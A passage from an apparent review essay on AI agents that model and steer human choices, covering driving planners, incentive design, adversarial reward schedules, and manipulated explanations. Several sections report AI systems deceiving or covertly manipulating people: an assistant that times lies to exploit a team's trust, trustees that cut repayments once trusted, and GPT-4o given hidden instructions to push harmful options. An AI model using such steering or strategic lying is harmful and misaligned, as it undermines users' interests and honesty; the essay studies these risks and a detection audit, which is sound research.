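$$u_H^*(x,u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x,u_R,u_H), \qquad u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x,u_R,u_H^*(x,u_R)\big)$$

The first optimisation sits inside the second, so the car has to work out the driver's best response to every plan it considers. To improve a plan, it also needs to know how a small change in the plan would change that response. At the driver's best response, the slope of $R_H$ is zero, and it has to stay zero as the plan changes, which gives

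$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

Suppose a driver wants to travel at 30 metres per second but also to match the speed $r$ of the car in front, so the reward for speed $s$ is $-(s-30)^2-(s-r)^2$. The second derivative with respect to $s$ is −4 and the mixed derivative with respect to $s$ and $r$ is 2, so the formula gives 0.5. Slowing the car in front by 2 metres per second therefore slows the driver by 1. The car in front carries out only the first step of its plan and then plans again, so it can correct for a driver who doesn't respond as predicted.

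The researchers learned the driver's reward function from one person's driving in a simulator. They then tested the planner on ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car's reward depended on making progress and avoiding collisions. In the other, the researchers added a term that rewarded a particular effect on the driver. When the term favoured a slower driver, the car pulled in front and drivers slowed down. When it favoured a driver further to the left or right, the car blocked two lanes and drivers moved over. At an intersection, the car backed up and more drivers went first. All three effects were statistically significant, although drivers didn't follow the predicted paths exactly.

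The study shows that influence planned with a rough model can work on people, at least in a simulator with one human driver at a time. It doesn't show that the nested optimisation was needed, because the control car wasn't designed to influence anyone. A handwritten rule such as "pull in front of people to slow them down" might have worked as well. The car in the user study was also given the goal of influencing drivers, whereas in the researchers' simulations some of the same behaviour appeared when the car's only goal was to reach its destination quickly.

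The planner's riskiest assumption is that the driver is watching. Someone looking at a phone won't brake for a merging car. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, let the car estimate what kind of driver it is dealing with and take actions that help it find out. They add a term to the car's reward for reducing its uncertainty:

$$r_R + \lambda\,\big[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big]$$

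Here $b_t$ is the car's current belief about the driver, $H$ is its entropy (a measure of uncertainty), and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to information. Suppose an attentive driver brakes 90% of the time when the car edges towards their lane, and a distracted one 20% of the time. If both types were equally likely initially, braking raises the probability that the driver is attentive to 82%, and failing to brake lowers it to 11%. If the car stays where it is, both types may drive the same way, in which case it learns nothing. Probing identified drivers significantly better than passive observation did. The car still had a penalty for collisions while it probed, but the planner can trade that penalty against information, so a real car would also need a firm limit.

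### Learning influence from recordings

Sadigh and colleagues' car depends on a reward function for the driver and on the driver acting almost optimally under it. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) drops both requirements. Its agent learns from recordings of pairs of people playing a simplified version of Overcooked, without using a simulator or practising with people.

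The agent can learn ways to influence people that nobody in the recordings tried. In one recording, a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down on a counter. In another, a player notices a plate nearby, abandons what they were doing and serves the soup. The learning method scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to, so the reward for serving soup in the second recording raises the score for putting down a plate in the first. The agent can therefore learn to leave a plate near its partner to get the soup served. Because the agent can't test what it learns this way, the method lowers the scores of actions that are rare in the recordings.

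For the first experiment, the researchers recorded 20 normal games and five in which one player secretly earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients to counters. They then doubled the reward for soup delivered by the human in one kitchen, and for soup containing only tomatoes in another. The agent played with ten people and earned more on average than agents trained to imitate the recordings and one trained by playing with copies of itself in a simulator. It also passed plates to its partner, which the researchers confirmed had never happened in the recordings.

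A second version of the agent tries to change what its partner does for the rest of the game. It chooses its actions using a summary of the partner's recent behaviour, a short list of numbers trained to help predict what happens next. This agent stood between its partner and the onions, and returned to cooking once the partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes.

To check whether the new agent scored well just by cooking efficiently, whatever its partner did, Hong and colleagues paired each agent with a program that always took onions and could not be influenced. All the agents then scored about the same, so the new agent's advantage with people probably came from changing their behaviour. They also report much higher scores in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because no soup is ready at the start. The same ten people took part in both experiments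 and may have improved as they played.

This agent doesn't need an explicit account of why a partner wants onions, only data on what players do when something is in their way. But it can't tell whether the partner has a good reason for wanting them. In these games the agent had been trained on the right score, but Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective would make people's performance worse by the same means.

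### Offering incentives when the rewards are hidden

A clinic that wants a physiotherapy patient to exercise could pay for each session. It could work out how much to pay if it knew how much the patient disliked exercising, but it usually doesn't know this. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, treat this as a problem of teaching someone a policy through incentives, and learn about the person from their response to each offer.

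The person has a reward function $R$ and the party offering the incentives has its own. The party can add a payment $\Delta(s)$ to any state $s$, after which the person follows the best policy for $R + \Delta$. Payments can't be negative, no single payment can be above a maximum, and the expected discounted total has to stay within a budget:

$$0 \le \Delta(s) \le \Delta_{\max}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Delta(s_t)\Big] \le D_{\max}$$

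The budget makes the problem hard even when the party knows $R$. Suppose the clinic has 5 to spend on three habits. Daily walks need an incentive of 4 and are worth 7 to the clinic, stretching needs 3 and is worth 5, and a pain diary needs 2 and is worth 3. Walking is the best value for money, but it leaves 1, which is too little for either of the others. Stretching and the diary together use the whole budget and are worth 8. With 20 habits there are about a million combinations. Zhang and Parkes prove that their problem is at least as hard as this one, known as the knapsack problem, so no known method solves every large case quickly. On a desktop computer of the time, their program took about 20 seconds for a task with 16 states and four to seven minutes for one with 20.

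Choosing which behaviour to pay for is the hard part. If the paying party has chosen a policy, it can find payments that induce that policy by solving a linear program, which computers do efficiently. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) describes this method.

When $R$ is hidden, the party starts with every reward function that fits the person's present behaviour. It picks one for which some affordable incentive should produce better behaviour than any seen so far, and offers that incentive. If the person does something unexpected, the party rules out every reward function inconsistent with the response. If they respond as expected, the party records the incentive as the best yet. It repeats this until no remaining reward function allows a worthwhile improvement.

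Zhang and Parkes assume that people always choose the option they value most, so their version of the impatient patient, for whom exercising has a net value of −0.5, would skip every evening. The clinic doesn't know this number. It knows only that exercising falls short of skipping by somewhere between 0 and 4, and it can afford to pay up to 2:

| Offer | Response | Possible shortfall afterwards |
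|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Skips | 0 to 4 |
| 0.3 | Skips | 0.3 to 4 |
| 1.1 | Exercises | 0.3 to 1.1 |

The clinic stops here because the patient is now exercising and the payment is within budget. It is probably paying more than necessary, since the method limits spending but doesn't minimise it. The clinic would also have stopped if the patient had refused an offer of 2, because no affordable offer could have worked.

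Zhang and Parkes prove that the process ends after a finite number of offers, with an incentive close to the best one within the budget. They tested it on a simulated child who likes to stop at the park on the way home from school, but whose parents want the child home. The best rule for choosing the next guess needed fewer than seven offers on average. Zhang, Parkes and Chen give conditions under which the number of offers grows only logarithmically. For example, if each offer halved the remaining range, it would take six offers to narrow a shortfall from between 0 and 4 to within 0.1.

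These numbers are too optimistic for real people, who make mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, the patient exercises on 38% of evenings without any payment. A single such evening would convince the clinic there was no shortfall, and it would never reconsider the true value. Zhang and Parkes suggest a Bayesian version as future work, in which each response only changes the odds. If the clinic offers 1.1, a patient with a shortfall of 0.5 accepts 65% of the time and one with a shortfall of 2 accepts 29%, so one acceptance favours the smaller shortfall by only 2.2 to 1. The clinic would need several more evenings to be confident. The method also assumes that the person doesn't think about future offers. A patient who noticed that refusing led to a better offer might refuse 0.6 and wait.

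A clinic may also have to make the same offer to everyone. *Multiagent Policy Teaching*, by Dufton and Larson, extends the method to several agents who share an environment and so all experience every change to it. A voucher large enough for the most reluctant patient is more than the others need, so a budget that would cover separate offers may not cover the same offer for everyone.

### When the person is still learning

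Policy teaching takes the person's rewards as fixed and assumes that they already know the best policy for those rewards. Zhang and Parkes leave the case of people who are still learning to future work. For example, suppose a new patient expects a session to be worth −0.5, would find it worth 1.5, and moves their estimate 30% of the way towards each new experience. On the first evening, the patient refuses a payment of 0.3, so the clinic rules out every shortfall below 0.3. The clinic then pays 1.1 for each of five sessions, after which the patient's estimate is 1.16. The patient would now exercise without payment, but the clinic has already ruled out that possibility.

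The clinic could give old responses less weight, but it would then need more responses to tell learning from noise. It would also have to value offers differently, because paying a patient who is still learning what exercise is like gives them experience as well as getting them to a session. A clinic that expects the patient to be pleasantly surprised could therefore pay for a few sessions and stop.

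That plan is less reliable if the patient attributes the pleasure of being paid to the exercise. Their estimate would then reach 2.08 after the same five sessions, and the first unpaid sessions would be disappointing. If a session is really worth −0.5 to them, the payments would have created only a temporary habit. Zhang and Parkes ask whether reward shaping, which adds rewards to help a machine learn faster, could be adapted to people whose rewards are hidden. The agent would still need to know whether the person would find the activity rewarding without the added rewards.

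### Acting on the discount factor or the burden

An agent can also try to change the decision process that makes exercising unattractive. In Behavior-Model RL, which Nofshin and colleagues developed for physiotherapy and similar tasks, the agent acts on the person's discount factor or on the burden of exercising. The agent earns a reward if the person reaches the goal. It loses some reward if the person drops out, and also each time it intervenes.

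The agent's prediction combines two probabilities:

$$P(s', a' \mid s, a, a_{AI}) = T(s' \mid s, a)\;\pi_H(a' \mid s, a_{AI})$$

The first is the chance that the patient's state changes from $s$ to $s'$ after their action $a$. The second is the chance of their next action $a'$, given the agent's intervention $a_{AI}$. In the model, an intervention lasts one step, but the patient decides at that step as though it were permanent.

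The researchers' model of the person, called a chainworld, is a row of states leading to recovery. Exercising moves the patient one state forward with probability $p_g$ and otherwise leaves them where they are. Skipping can lose progress or make them give up altogether. If the patient is $k$ states from recovery and always exercises, the value of doing so is

$$V = r_g\,q^k + r_b\,\frac{1-q^k}{1-\gamma}, \qquad q = \frac{\gamma p_g}{1-\gamma(1-p_g)}$$

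where $r_g$ is the reward for recovering and $r_b$ the (negative) reward for each session. The number $q$ is the discount for each state still to cross, allowing for sessions that make no progress. The first term is therefore the discounted recovery and the second is the total burden of getting there.

Suppose recovery is worth 20, a session costs 3 and moves the patient forward half the time, and skipping is worth 0. The patient's discount factor is 0.5. The agent can send a message that raises it to 0.9 or offer gentler exercises that cost only 1:

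| States from recovery | Value with no help | With the message | With gentler exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| 2 | −3.1 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −5.0 | −2.6 | −1.2 |

The patient exercises unaided when one state from recovery. At two states, either intervention works, so the agent picks the cheaper one. At three, neither works, so the agent does nothing. Nofshin and colleagues prove that every chainworld leads to a plan with these three zones, though some may be empty. When interventions are expensive, the agent may wait until the patient is closer to recovery, even though it could help earlier.

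They also prove that, conversely, if the best plan for a more complicated person has the same three zones, some chainworld produces the same plan. Such a person might become more motivated as the goal gets closer, or might drop out for any of several reasons. The agent can therefore choose the right interventions with a model that is wrong about the person, provided it is right about where help makes a difference. This is useful when there are only tens or hundreds of interactions to learn from, but it also means that getting someone to the goal doesn't confirm the model's explanation of why they were stuck.

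In simulations where people really did follow the chainworld model, the agent did as well as one that knew everybody's parameters, and got there in fewer episodes than the alternatives. A standard method with no model of the person needed hundreds of episodes to do better than random. The researchers then made the simulated people differ from the model. These are some of the agents' average rewards in the sixth episode, where higher is better:

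| How people differ from the model | Chainworld, small difference | Best alternative, small difference | Chainworld, large difference | Best alternative, large difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of dropping out varies | −5.0 | −14.8 | −6.4 | −12.1 |
| Discount factor varies | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Choices are noisy | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Burden varies | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
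| Progress is measured wrongly | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

The chainworld mostly keeps its advantage when errors are small. It loses that advantage when choices are noisier or the discount factor is unstable, and it performs worse than the alternatives when progress is measured wrongly. For a physiotherapy app, measuring recovery well would therefore take priority over improving the theory of motivation. The results also cover only simulated people whom an agent with perfect information could have brought to the goal. A real app would also have patients outside this group, and it might give no help to those furthest from recovery.

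Nofshin and colleagues also assume that interventions don't wear off with repetition, although research on health apps has found that they do. In the example, if repetition weakened the message so that it raised the discount factor only to 0.7, exercising two states from recovery would be worth −1.3 and the message would stop working. None of these results includes human data. *Leveraging Interpretable Human Models to Personalize AI interventions for Behavior Change* (Nofshin, 2024) describes a flashcard app under development for a first test with people, which would measure whether they met their weekly target for study sessions.

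### Points that bring the future forward

Game points have been tested on people. Falk Lieder and three colleagues published a method in 2019 for computing points that make the best long-term choice the most attractive one immediately. If $V^*(s)$ is the value of a state under the best policy, moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns

$$f(s,s') = \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

This incentive is potential shaping with the value function as the potential, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding it to the ordinary reward makes each action's immediate payoff equal to its long-run value minus the value of the best action. Someone who considers only the next step would then choose as well as a perfect planner.

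A designer with a discount factor of 0.9 gives the patient's improved shoulder a value of 5 and tonight a value of 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5. The app awards 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 points for exercising, which cancels the effort, and deducts 1.5 points for skipping. When the benefit arrives, the app deducts 5 points because the patient received them in advance. Exercising is now worth 1.5 points more than skipping, whatever the patient's own discount factor, so the impatient patient exercises on 82% of evenings instead of 38%.

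Lieder and colleagues first tested the method in a game where people planned flights between cities and the best route began with a loss. The median player lost 18.75 points per trial without help and gained 5 with computed incentives. Incentives based on an estimate of the value function also helped, though less. A simpler scheme that rewarded players for moving towards the most profitable city made no significant difference. In a second experiment, displaying stars helped when they showed the sum of the payoff and the computed incentive, but not when players had to add the two themselves.

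The third experiment was closer to everyday life. Participants had a to-do list of five writing assignments and would earn $20 if they finished all of them by a distant deadline. About 85% finished all five with computed incentives, compared with 56% in the control groups, which had either no points or the same number of points for every task. Most of the improvement came from getting people started. The share who finished the first assignment rose from 60% to 87%, and nearly everyone who finished one went on to finish the rest.

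In the last experiment, the list contained one project worth $20 and another, equally difficult, worth $1. Of the participants with computed points, 11% worked on the $1 project, compared with 42% of those whose points depended on the length of each task and 33% of those without points. Computed points did not significantly increase completion of the $20 project, and participants who received them did not report feeling less autonomous.

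These experiments support computing incentives from long-term value instead of guessing them. But the researchers set the payments, so they already knew what finishing the list was worth. A health app would have to infer what a goal is worth to each user. *Computing Optimal Incentive Structures*, a project page from the European AI research network ELLIS, lists incentives personalised through inverse reinforcement learning as work in progress.

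The theorem also protects people less than it seems to. It guarantees that points won't change the best policy only for someone who discounts the future at the rate used in the calculation, and the points are meant for people who discount it more heavily. Suppose an impatient patient values the benefit at 2.78, while the app assumes 5. For a patient with a discount factor of 0.9, exercising would still be a bad choice after the later deduction of 5 points. With a discount factor of 0.5, the deduction counts for half its face value, and the patient exercises on 60% of evenings instead of the 17% expected without points. Each of those sessions is worth −0.5 by the designer's long-term standard.

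### One reward, three patients

Now give the patient an immediate reward of 2 for each session. Under all three explanations of why they exercise on 38% of evenings, the net value of exercising is −0.5, so the reward raises it to 1.5 and the chance of exercising to 0.82. The last column of this table leaves the reward out and values the session by the patient's own goals, using a discount factor of 0.9 and the fact that the exercises work:

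| Patient | Chance now | With a reward of 2 | With computed points | Value of a session to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| Little to gain | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.38 | −0.5 |
| Misinformed | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 1.5 |

Over 30 evenings, the reward adds about 13 sessions for each patient, so an agent scored on sessions would count it as equally successful for all three. Measured by each patient's own goals, however, those sessions are worth about 20 in total to the impatient patient, about 20 to the misinformed one, and about −7 to the patient with little to gain.

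The type of reward determines whether the patient with little to gain ends up worse off. If it is money worth 2, they gain 1.5 overall from each session, although they would be better off if the clinic gave them the money and let them stay at home. If it is a badge that feels worth 2 for a moment and is worth nothing afterwards, they lose 0.5 from each extra session.

An agent needs to know much less to motivate someone than to help them. Suppose it offers a patient a reward for exercising. To choose the reward, it needs to know only the net value the patient places on exercising and how reliably the patient acts on that value, and it can find a large enough reward by trial and error, as in policy teaching. To know whether the reward does the patient any good, it has to work out how effort, benefit, impatience and belief each contribute to that net value, and it can't learn this from the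 patient's response to the reward.

Some interventions are safer because they wouldn't change the behaviour of a patient with nothing to gain. A message about the future can't persuade the patient with little to gain, because the benefit of 2.78 is less than the effort of 3 even without discounting. Accurate information about the exercises changes only the misinformed patient's behaviour. Computed points affect only the impatient patient in this example, as long as the app deducts them later. If the app awards the 3 points for exercising but makes neither deduction, the points are simply a bonus, and all three patients exercise on 92% of evenings.

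Gentler exercises make the session itself take less effort. If they are just as effective and reduce the effort from 3 to 1, a session is worth 1.5 even to the patient with little to gain. An agent that can't yet tell the three patients apart could therefore start with gentler exercises and accurate information, and hold back the bonus until it has asked the patient what they hope to get from treatment.

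## Experiments that steer people's choices

Dan and Loewenstein's competition between psychological intuition and mathematical models directly tested whether a model of people is accurate enough to steer real people, which simulated patients can't show. Two papers on its results appeared in 2025.

### The choice engineering competition

Every entry had to place 25 rewards on each of two options over 100 choices, so the designers controlled only the timing. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, got 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward they found. After each choice, they learned only whether it had earned a reward. An entry's score was the share of choices that went to the option it was secretly promoting (the target). A score of 50% meant no influence.

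The competition had two tracks. In the fixed track, designers wrote the whole reward schedule in advance. In the adaptive track, they submitted a program that used the participant's choices so far to place the next reward. Each of the 3,521 participants faced a single entry. The organisers sent more people to the entries that were doing well, so the scores of the leading entries are the most precise.

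*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concludes that quantitative models shaped behaviour most successfully. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their own algorithm, based on a qualitative idea about regularity, beat every other entry. The two claims conflict less than they seem to because the best model-based schedule was fixed, while the regularity algorithm was adaptive.

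The winner of the fixed track used CATIE, the model that combines pattern-matching with trends, habit and exploration. Its schedule scored about 65%, calculated from the margins by which the regularity algorithm beat it. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that it significantly outperformed schedules based on intuition and on Q-learning (the simple prediction-error learner). People responded to the CATIE schedule far more strongly than Dan and Loewenstein's simulated Q-learner had responded to theirs (53%), which is evidence that people don't choose like a Q-learner.

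Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein suggest using such competitions to compare models in general. The competitions score each model on how far its schedule shifts people's choices, whereas the usual methods score a model on how well it fits recorded choices and then have to correct for its complexity. But the competition score also depends on how well each team searched the roughly 6 × 10<sup>46</sup> possible fixed schedules, so a good model could lose because of a poor search.

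In the fixed track, the best model clearly beat a poor one but had only a small lead over the best intuitive schedule. The regularity team also entered this track, with schedules based on rules of thumb. They put the target's rewards early and most of the other option's rewards late. They put the rest just after a win on the target, because they expected people not to switch straight after winning. *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account, reports that their best fixed schedule scored about 64%, not significantly different from the winner. The university's statement about intuition therefore can't apply to every intuitive schedule.

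### A pattern as bait

The adaptive algorithm came from informal tests in the laboratory, where colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic of the rewards. The team guessed that people enjoy finding a pattern and will keep choosing an option to confirm it. The team named the algorithm RaCaS, for "regularity as carrot and stick".

At first, the algorithm rewards every second choice of the target. From trial 12 it rewards every third choice, then every fourth, and by trial 41 every fifth, after which rewards become more frequent again. If the participant tries the other option, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the algorithm returns to an easier pattern. It places the other option's rewards on trials where it predicts the participant will choose the target, and saves any that remain for the end.

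Two slightly different versions of RaCaS scored 70.4% and 69.2%, an average of 69.8% over 262 people. This average is about five percentage points above the winning fixed schedule, but adaptive programs have an advantage whatever idea they use. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, letting a schedule adapt raised its score against a Q-learner from 64% to 70% with no change in the underlying model. RaCaS also beat the other adaptive entries, which is a fairer comparison. A qualitative principle can therefore outperform the quantitative models that were entered, though better quantitative models might have matched it.

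The evidence that regularity itself attracted people is weaker. RaCaS participants found about three quarters of their rewards on the target. Given how often they chose each option, roughly 27% of their target choices were rewarded, compared with 21% of their other choices. Someone who ignored patterns and learned only from rewards would also have come to prefer the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the appeal of a pattern from a sense of control or a dislike of uncertainty. Giving the same rewards in an irregular order would be a good test of whether regularity matters.

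The steering also cost participants money, though the sums were tiny. RaCaS, the entry that did best for its designers, was among the worst for the people it steered. Its participants were trying to earn as much as they could, but they found about 25.4 of the 50 rewards on average, not significantly more than the 25 expected from choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 and the rest found 24.6, compared with 30.6 and 28.6 under the other entries.

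RaCaS had an effect of 1.16 standard deviations. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast this with a meta-analysis of nudges, which found an average effect of 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. Much of the difference is probably due to the setting. RaCaS controlled every reward in the task, and participants, unlike a physiotherapy patient deciding whether to exercise, had no reasons of their own to prefer either option.

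### Training an adversary on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, replaced both the theorist's equation and the psychologist's intuition with learning. Their method has three steps:

1. They fit a small recurrent network, the learner model, to the choices of people doing a task under ordinary conditions.
2. They train a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. It sets the rewards or the stimuli for the learner model, whose parameters no longer change, and earns a reward of its own whenever the learner model does what the adversary's designer wants.
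3. The adversary then faces real people. The learner model stops choosing and instead tracks each person's choices, so that its hidden state tells the adversary what this person is likely to do next.

Training an adversary directly on people would require far too many participants. The method therefore relies on the learner model to predict how people will respond to reward sequences that nobody in the original data experienced.

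The first task followed the rules of the choice engineering competition. To check the method, the researchers applied it to 1,000 simulated Q-learners, without telling the networks what kind of chooser they faced. They then trained a learner model on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. The table gives the share of choices that went to the target:

| Adversary trained on | Used on | Target choices |
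|---|---|---|
| Model of Q-learners | The same model | 73.8% |
| Model of Q-learners | Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Model of people | The same model | 76.4% |
| Model of people | People | 70% |
| Model of people | Q-learners | 55.2% |
| Model of Q-learners | Model of people | 58.1% |

With people, the adversary achieved about three quarters of the influence predicted in simulation (20 points above chance instead of 26.4). For Q-learners, the prediction was almost exactly right. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the test may have differed from those in the training data. The learner model could also be wrong about the unusual situations that the adversary creates, a problem they call extrapolation error. To limit this error, they used small networks with at most ten units. They also suggest retraining the learner model on people's responses to the adversary and repeating the process.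 They conjecture that this would often converge.

The 70% is almost the same as RaCaS's 69.8%, although the participants were different. On the same task, a trained adversary with no psychological theory did about as well as a handwritten program with no mathematical model of choice.

In simulations, the adversary starts by rewarding the target option repeatedly. Once the chooser has settled on the target, the adversary uses up the other option's rewards by assigning them when the chooser won't pick that option, and rewards the target only occasionally to save rewards for later. If the chooser tries the other option, the adversary briefly rewards the target more often. Some simulated choosers tended to return to the target straight after an unrewarded try of the other option, so the adversary learned to place a reward on the other option just as they switched back.

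### What happens when the model is wrong

In the last two rows of the table, the adversary is paired with a chooser it wasn't trained for. The adversary trained on people has only 5.2 points of influence over a Q-learner, less than a quarter of what the adversary trained on the Q-learner achieves. That is about the same as the fixed rule of thumb achieved in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations. An adaptive schedule designed for CATIE did worse still in those simulations, with a Q-learner choosing the target option 52% of the time.

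The loss is so large because the adversary's tactics depend on timing. A reward on the other option doesn't hurt the adversary's score if the chooser doesn't pick that option, but if they do, they learn to favour it. Optimisation pushes the adversary to rely on the finest details of the model's behaviour, which are the most likely to be wrong. A rule of thumb uses only broad tendencies that many kinds of chooser share, so it loses less when the model is wrong.

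Both swapped results come from simulations. The 58.1% is the learner model's prediction of how people would respond to an adversary designed for Q-learners, and the same model overestimated the success of the adversary designed for people by six points. Even so, the drop makes it unlikely that the 70% came from tactics that would work on any decision-maker, and it suggests that the model trained on human data had captured something about people that Q-learning leaves out.

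An agent's success in a simulation that uses the model it was trained on is weak evidence that it will work on people. Designers would learn more by training the agent on one plausible model and testing it on several others before any patient uses it. An agent that influences only the model it was trained on is probably exploiting that model's peculiarities.

### Provoking mistakes and managing trust

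In Dezfouli and colleagues' second task, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another. The correct response was to press in 90% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about how each person was doing. People made 11.7 errors on average with the adversary's order and 9.5 with a random one.

The adversary put more of the "hold back" trials late in the task, when people were more likely to make mistakes. It didn't put them all at the end, because people would then have had to stay alert only briefly. The difference of 2.2 errors is statistically significant, but some of it could come from recruiting the two groups at different times. The researchers did this because they needed data from the random order before they could train the adversary.

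The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. People played the investor. The researchers used a learner model based on 232 people who had played against random repayments to train two trustees, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

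The profit-seeking trustee began with generous repayments, cut them once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair one. The fair trustee also had to influence people, because its goal of equal earnings depended on how much they invested. If someone invests 4 units, they keep 16 and the trustee has at most 12, so no repayment can make that round equal. If they invest 10, the trustee can return 10 of the 30 it receives and both end up with 20. The fair trustee therefore repaid generously at first to encourage larger investments, and it left a smaller gap in earnings than the other two. The profit-seeking and fair trustees relied on the same model of people and differed only in the score they were trained on.

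An assistant can similarly exploit trust in its answers. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), teams of three students answered trivia questions with an AI assistant and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The assistant was right 75% of the time for ten rounds. Over the next 15, it used a model of the team's trust to decide when a wrong answer would do the most damage, given that each error would reduce its later influence. When it lied, it endorsed the answer of the strongest player who had the question wrong. The researchers tested a hand-built model of trust and a neural network on 25 teams in total. Both versions lowered the teams' scores. The neural network predicted trust better and posed the greater risk.

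### Detecting steering from behaviour

The people in these experiments saw ordinary-looking rewards, and nothing on the screen showed that a program was placing the rewards to change their choices. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) propose looking for steering in records of people's behaviour. They fit a recurrent network with four hidden units, small enough to analyse mathematically, and find its fixed points. A fixed point is the preference a person would settle at if the same event, such as choosing one option and winning nothing, kept happening.

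In the two-option task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from log-odds of −0.24 (a probability of 44%) under ordinary rewards to 1.11 (75%) under an adversary. This would be consistent with the tactic of rewarding the target only occasionally, which teaches people to keep choosing an option when it stops being rewarded. The proposed audit fits the network to a service's logs, calculates this fixed point for each user, and flags users whose fixed point has drifted outside the range found in people nobody is steering.

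George and colleagues also report that 36% of people resisted steering, and that a person's fixed points before any steering predict their susceptibility (a correlation of −0.60). If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, some negative correlation is automatic, because anyone whose first measurement is low by chance will tend to show a larger rise. Predicting susceptibility from a separate task would avoid this.

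Suppose a regulator applies the audit to a physiotherapy app with 1,000 users, and the audit flags 64% of the users whom the app covertly steers and 5% of the others. If the app steers ten people, the audit flags about six of them, along with about 50 who have drifted for other reasons. If the app steers everybody, the audit flags 640, which ordinary drift would not explain. The method is better suited to judging a service than to telling one patient that an app has manipulated them. Even then, a change in the logs could come from encouragement that patients had asked for, so the regulator would also need to know what the app had promised.

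### Explanations written for their effect

AI systems that advise people often show scores for how much each piece of information counted for or against a recommendation. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether someone could steer people's decisions by changing only these scores. After seeing the AI's recommendation and the scores, participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a text was biased or toxic.

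The researchers first recorded 42 to 80 people on each task and fitted a small neural network, $H$, to predict a person's decision from the case $x$, the recommendation $y_m$ and the explanation $e$. It was right for 65% to 79% of decisions. They then searched for the explanation $e'$ that made a chosen decision $\hat{y}$ as likely as possible:

$$\min_{e'}\; L\big(H(x, y_m, e'),\, \hat{y}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i e'_i\Big) = y_m$$

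Here $L$ is the prediction error with respect to the chosen decision, and $y_m$ is 1 or −1. The constraint requires the scores to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation. For example, suppose an AI recommends more exercise for a patient, with a score of 0.4 for good movement and −0.1 for pain. Scores of 0.9 and −0.8 support the same recommendation but draw much more attention to the pain. The search starts from random numbers rather than the original explanation, so the result may have nothing to do with how the AI reached its recommendation.

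In one experiment, the chosen decisions discriminated between groups, such as by rating men as high earners and women as low earners. People who saw the manipulated explanations made significantly less fair decisions about income and reoffending than people who saw standard ones, as measured by the gap in false positives between groups. The gap in false negatives grew significantly for biased texts, but the evidence for toxic texts was only marginal.

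In another experiment, researchers manipulated the AI's explanations to steer people towards a decision from a method that combines people's independent judgements with the AI's and is usually more accurate than either. These explanations made people significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks. The exception was the task on toxic texts, where people with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

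Participants rated the manipulated explanations as about equally transparent, useful and trustworthy, whichever purpose they served. The lack of significant differences doesn't prove that nobody noticed the manipulation, but it means that user ratings would be a poor safeguard. The learner was far from perfect, but a model that mispredicts a quarter of individual decisions can still shift the average, because an explanation only has to make the intended decision somewhat more likely.

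### Assistants with hidden objectives

A language model can steer people in conversation without a separately fitted model of how they choose. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed either purchases or emotional problems with GPT-4o. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For a purchase, the harmful options might be a product that probably didn't exist, one over budget, and one with a costly subscription. People rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

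One version of the assistant was told to help. Another had a hidden instruction to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one:

| Assistant | Purchases: to harmful | Purchases: to best | Emotional: to harmful | Emotional: to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
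| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, including 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral assistant. The difference between the groups remains large either way.)

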